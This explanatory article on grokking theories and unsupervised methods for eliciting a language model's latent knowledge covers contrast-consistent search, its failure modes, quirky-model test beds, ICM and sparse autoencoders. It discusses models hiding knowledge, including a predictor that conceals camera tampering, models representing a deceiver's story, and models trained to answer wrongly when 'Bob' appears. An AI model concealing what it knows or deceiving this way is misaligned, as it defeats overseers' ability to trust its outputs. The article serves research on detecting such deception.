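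Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking is a change from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy phase, a network fits the data by recombining the random features it started with, which can work for the training examples without capturing the rule. Later it learns new features suited to the task, and test performance improves. Multiplying the network's outputs by a large constant makes training lazier, because tiny changes to the parameters can then fit the data. By changing only this constant, they could lengthen or remove the delay before generalisation, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

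This offers an answer to the question Varma and colleagues left open, why the general solution comes late. It also shows that grokking does not require a falling norm. Efficiency may still matter when there is weight decay, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy phase. The two theories can also explain some of the same evidence. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found a weaker form of grokking on images, film reviews and molecules in networks with unusually large starting parameters. Varma and colleagues think those large parameters slow learning, while Kumar and colleagues think they lead to lazy training.

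Work from 2026 brings the theories closer together. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the change from lazy to rich training as a consequence of weight decay. It predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and thousands of networks trained on modular addition followed this pattern. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, reaches a similar rule from a linear model in which weight decay is the only force left once the network fits the data.

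In an experiment in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all ten networks grokked at each weight-decay setting from 0.1 to 1. They grokked about six times sooner at 1 than at 0.1. None grokked at 0.01 or below, or at 5. These results support the circuit theory's claim that stronger weight decay speeds up the switch, but also show that too much prevents it.

The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which is odd if weight decay mainly sets the speed. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to rounding errors. Without weight decay, the logits keep growing after the network has memorised the data. If the correct logit is 30 higher than the rest, the probability of all the other answers is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away. The computed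 loss is then exactly zero, and learning stalls before the network generalises. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a slower-growing function called StableMax, networks grokked on the standard tasks without regularisation.

One effect of weight decay may therefore be to keep the logits small enough for learning to continue. The result fits the reply by Varma and colleagues that another factor also favours generalisation, but it does not show that this factor is efficiency. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds delayed generalisation without weight decay in a theoretical model, where regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance.

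Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments refute explanations based on weight decay and falling norm. Their evidence is less convincing because the networks that generalised without weight decay had a teacher. The teacher had grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and a student learning arithmetic modulo 107 was trained using the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalised from only 20% of the data while its norm grew. Without a teacher or weight decay, networks did not grok within 15,000 steps even on 30% of the data. The teacher's outputs contain information that the training examples lack, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a network finds the rule by itself.

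Singh and colleagues also put the critical size at about 25% of the data, but they trained for at most 30,000 steps. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 12% of the data, and it fully generalised after about 18 million epochs. A threshold measured in short runs may partly depend on how long the networks were trained.

The circuit theory also leaves out network size. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends the experiments of Varma and colleagues to networks of different widths and finds that wider ones need less data to generalise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) studies size in terms of the competing timescales of memorising and generalising.

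It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, although *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for a similar change from memorising to generalising in their training. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter there too, but they do not expect the same sharp jump. Grokking needs a gap in efficiency between memorising and generalising circuits, and a language model has many circuits that probably cover a wide range of efficiencies. Repeating the data also matters. When Nanda and colleagues gave a network fresh five-digit sums at every step, its training and test performance improved together, and it grokked only when they limited it to 700 examples. Language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, which is closer to the case without grokking.

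## Can a language model's knowledge be found without labels?

A network's outputs may not include everything it has inferred, even if it has learned a general rule. Varma gave Filan the example of someone who wants to know whether a house is safe and has a model that predicts the next frames of a video. If an intruder tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing an empty room, a very capable model could infer that this has happened, but it would still predict an empty room because that is what the camera will show. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021.

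The usual way to find out what a model knows is to collect statements that people have labelled true or false and train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish them. But in a 2024 talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Varma pointed out that labels are missing in the riskiest cases. As AI systems get stronger, people can often measure how well a system does a task without knowing how it does it. Even where labels exist, a probe trained on human judgements may learn what people believe instead of what the model knows.

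### How contrast-consistent search works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find a model's knowledge without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers record the model's activations at the end of each text. These activations reflect two obvious differences between the texts, which are the last word and whether the text is true. In a step called normalisation, the researchers remove the first difference by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts.

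The probe then takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

- **Consistency loss:** (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))², which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one.
- **Confidence loss:** the square of the smaller probability. Without it, a probe that always gave 0.5 and 0.5 would be perfect.

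To answer a question, the probe averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means "true", because a probe with every answer reversed has the same loss. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt tested the method's purpose more directly. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate at 83.8%. These prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so the same test could not be done on them.

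### Why the loss does not single out knowledge

The DeepMind team was initially optimistic about CCS, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that its loss does not favour knowledge over other properties.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" for the question about cats, so its answer is "yes". Its consistency loss is 0 and its confidence loss is 0.01, for a total of 0.01. If we swap the two outputs on this question alone, the total is still 0.01 but the answer becomes "no". We can do the same for any other question. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and for each set there is a probe that produces it with the same loss.

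The paper's second theorem, which covers any starting probe, uses this idea. The proof replaces each output p with 1 − p instead of swapping the pair. This requires a small correction to the confidence loss, because the original loss rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1.

The first theorem is that a probe can achieve a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question begins with "What". The probe could output 1 and 0 for every question that does, and 0 and 1 for every question that doesn't. It would be perfectly consistent and confident without using any information about the right answers.

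The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that CCS could learn them, since its linear probe cannot express every possible set of answers. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, but argue that what CCS finds then depends on inductive bias, including the choice of prompt, model and training method. Nothing guarantees that this bias favours knowledge. CCS could still work in practice, but experiments would have to show that it does.

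### What the probes found instead

The team tested the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of them tuned to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they tried two standard ways of finding patterns without labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

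In the first experiment, the task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods fell to about 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and k-means mostly identified the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

Other CCS probes learned neither the word nor the sentiment, and Varma told Filan that the team could not work out what those probes had learned. Burns and colleagues had trained ten probes each time and kept the one with the lowest loss. That would not have helped here because, as Varma recalled, the probes with lower loss were the ones that had learned the random word.

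This effect of a random word is surprising because the word appears in both halves of a contrast pair. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both halves the same probability and have a high loss. The table shows how the word can still affect the probe, with "positive" and "Banana" coded as 1, and "negative" and "Shed" as −1.

| End of the text | Label | Word | Label × word |
|---|---|---|---|
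| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Normalisation removes the label, which is always 1 in the "positive" texts, but not the product in the last column, which averages zero over those texts. The product also has opposite values in the two halves of each pair, as CCS requires, and a probe that reads it sorts the questions by their random word. But a linear probe cannot multiply the label by the word, so the model must already have computed something that depends on both.

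Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted that models would compute such combinations for no apparent reason, and tested the idea on LLaMA-2-13B. Marks gave the model statements about cities, each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and some containing "not". A linear probe could read the combination of the name and the "not" almost perfectly, although the model had no obvious use for it. When Marks shuffled the model's parameters, the probe did no better than it could have by reading the two features separately. This suggests that the combinations come from what the model learned. Varma had thought it plausible that an untrained network would show the banana effect, but had not checked.

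### Alice's opinions and the wording of prompts

The next experiment added an opinion to the prompt, because real data are unlikely to contain anything as odd as "Banana". The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her randomly chosen opinion on whether each review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The instruction-tuned T5 showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

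This does not prove that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe might only detect whether her word, such as "positive", matched the label at the end. Varma also told Filan that a probe might simply be predicting the model's next word.

In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to identify the topics of short texts, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, always answering wrongly when the topic was a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. On the instruction-tuned T5, every method remained accurate.

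This result may not generalize. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models. They still found that Alice's stated opinions often distracted the probes, but less than in the original experiments.

The researchers also tried different prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". In a similar test on the model Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found that the accuracy of PCA rose from 66% to 79%, while a probe trained with labels was 81% accurate with every prompt. The information was therefore equally available with every prompt, but the wording affected whether PCA could find it,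 and a researcher without labels would not know which prompt made PCA more accurate.

In the last experiment, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods would. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree 68% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues took the higher agreement as evidence that the consistency loss does little. Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, had already calculated from the original CCS results that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS.

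However, PCA and CCS are more similar than they seem. PCA finds the direction in which the two halves of a contrast pair differ most. If the halves score 1 and −1 in some direction, they differ by 2, but if both score 1, they differ by zero. PCA therefore favours features that are strong and have opposite signs in the two halves, which is close to what CCS selects for. Varma found this argument plausible when Filan put it to him. The results of both methods seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs.

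### Can a method tell a model's knowledge from a character's beliefs?

A method could check other rules besides negation. For example, if a model represents A as true, and A implies B, it should also represent B as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect extra rules to eliminate crude distractors like "Banana", but not the beliefs of people the model simulates. Predicting internet text requires information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

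Varma gave the example of a factual question on which Republicans and Democrats disagree. A model may represent both the right answer and what each group would say, and either could be more prominent. A more capable model might also represent the false story that a deceiver wants people to believe, along with all the evidence that would have to fit it.

Burns suggested that only a few features would pass the consistency checks, so researchers could examine each one. The DeepMind team expected that far too many would pass for that to work, but had little direct evidence. When they tried to make CCS recover mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, they mostly got inaccurate and inconsistent probes. They thought their hypothesis was probably still right and that a weak model or a bug might explain the failure.

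Five of the six authors also thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help to put alignment strategies into practice, and 70% likely that the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency would not.

Varma was more hopeful about combining consistency checks with labels for cases where people know the truth. Whenever a probe failed, researchers would collect better labels for that kind of situation, so the probe would never have to generalise very far. He thought this would probably work "pretty well up to some point". Beyond that point, a model might use concepts that people have no words for. There would be no reason for the model to store them in a form that is easy to convert into language, and a linear probe might not find them.

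Researchers could also look for differences between how a model computes what is true and how it computes what a character believes. The model might have to compute the truth first, so the truth might appear in earlier layers or require a shorter computation. Varma knew of no such difference that researchers could already rely on.

### Later methods and test beds

Laurito and colleagues found a partial remedy for distractors. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, sort the pairs into clusters by these averages, and normalise each cluster separately. "Banana" appears in both halves, so it affects the average. Within the "Banana" cluster, the product in the table is the same as the label, and normalisation removes it. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS in the random-word experiment from 53% to 77%. The method depends on the averages containing no information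 about the right answer. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, normalisation would also remove the information about the right answer. The method did not change the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's knowledge from a character's.

Varma told Filan that he wanted more test beds, meaning models with hidden knowledge that researchers already know about, for testing these methods. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had built some for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, when the prompt mentions Bob, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high.

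The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best probe, which used labels, recovered 75% of the gap in performance between Bob's errors and the truth. CCS recovered 54%. It recovered only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including those that people might be unable to label, even though the ability to use such questions was supposed to be its advantage.

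CCS probes that worked on the easy Alice questions did usually work on the hard Bob questions too, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes reproduced Bob's errors unless the researchers chose the layer carefully. Mallen and colleagues suggest building CCS's bias into a method that uses labels, much like the combination Varma favoured. They also trained a detector that flagged Bob's answers as abnormal without having seen examples of them. These results are encouraging, but the models had learned their errors in a brief round of extra training, and the knowledge of a model that had learned to deceive in some other way might be harder to find.

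The best evidence for unsupervised methods comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM uses a model's predictions instead of a probe. It starts with a few random labels and searches for a full set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Labelling every answer "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so ICM adds simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

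On TruthfulQA and a set of maths problems, ICM did as well as training on correct labels. It was 80% accurate at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues used a version of it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched one trained with human labels. This counts against the DeepMind team's 70% forecast, at least for ordinary training.

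But ICM has the same basic weakness as CCS. It finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because the model had no link between a poem's quality and the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps to explain this by showing that the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description under the original model. This inductive bias helps only if the desired concept also has a short description under that model.

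Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy because no other feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a clear answer. They built datasets without these advantages and found that no method was reliable on any of the three problems. Combining unsupervised methods with training on easy labelled questions helped only partly, which is a setback for the approach Varma favoured. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, also worked on ICM and had earlier shown that even probes with random weights can look accurate once someone chooses which side means "true".

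### Sparse autoencoders

Varma next worked on sparse autoencoders, another way to read activations without labels. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature and try to work out what it represents. Unlike CCS, the method is not designed to find truth in particular, so someone still has to decide whether any feature represents the model's knowledge. Filan added that the features need to be ones the network uses, not just patterns in the autoencoder's training data.

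Two papers that Varma co-wrote in 2024 address a flaw in the usual penalty, which grows with the size of each feature and so makes the autoencoder underestimate it. Suppose a feature should have a value of 1, but training minimises (1 − a)² + 0.4a, where a is the value the autoencoder gives it. This is lowest when a is 0.8. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* separates the decision to use a feature from the estimate of its size. The second paper's method, JumpReLU, sets values below a threshold to zero, leaves larger ones unchanged, and penalises the number of active features instead of their size. With a fixed penalty of 0.4 for using the feature in the example, the best value is 1. The hundreds of autoencoders in Gemma Scope use JumpReLU.

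Google DeepMind's own interpretability team reported less encouraging results in March 2025, when it tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes worked very well, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on, while probes limited to a few sparse-autoencoder features generalised worse. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. However, both kinds of probe learned from labels, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether sparse autoencoders can reveal something nobody knew to look for.
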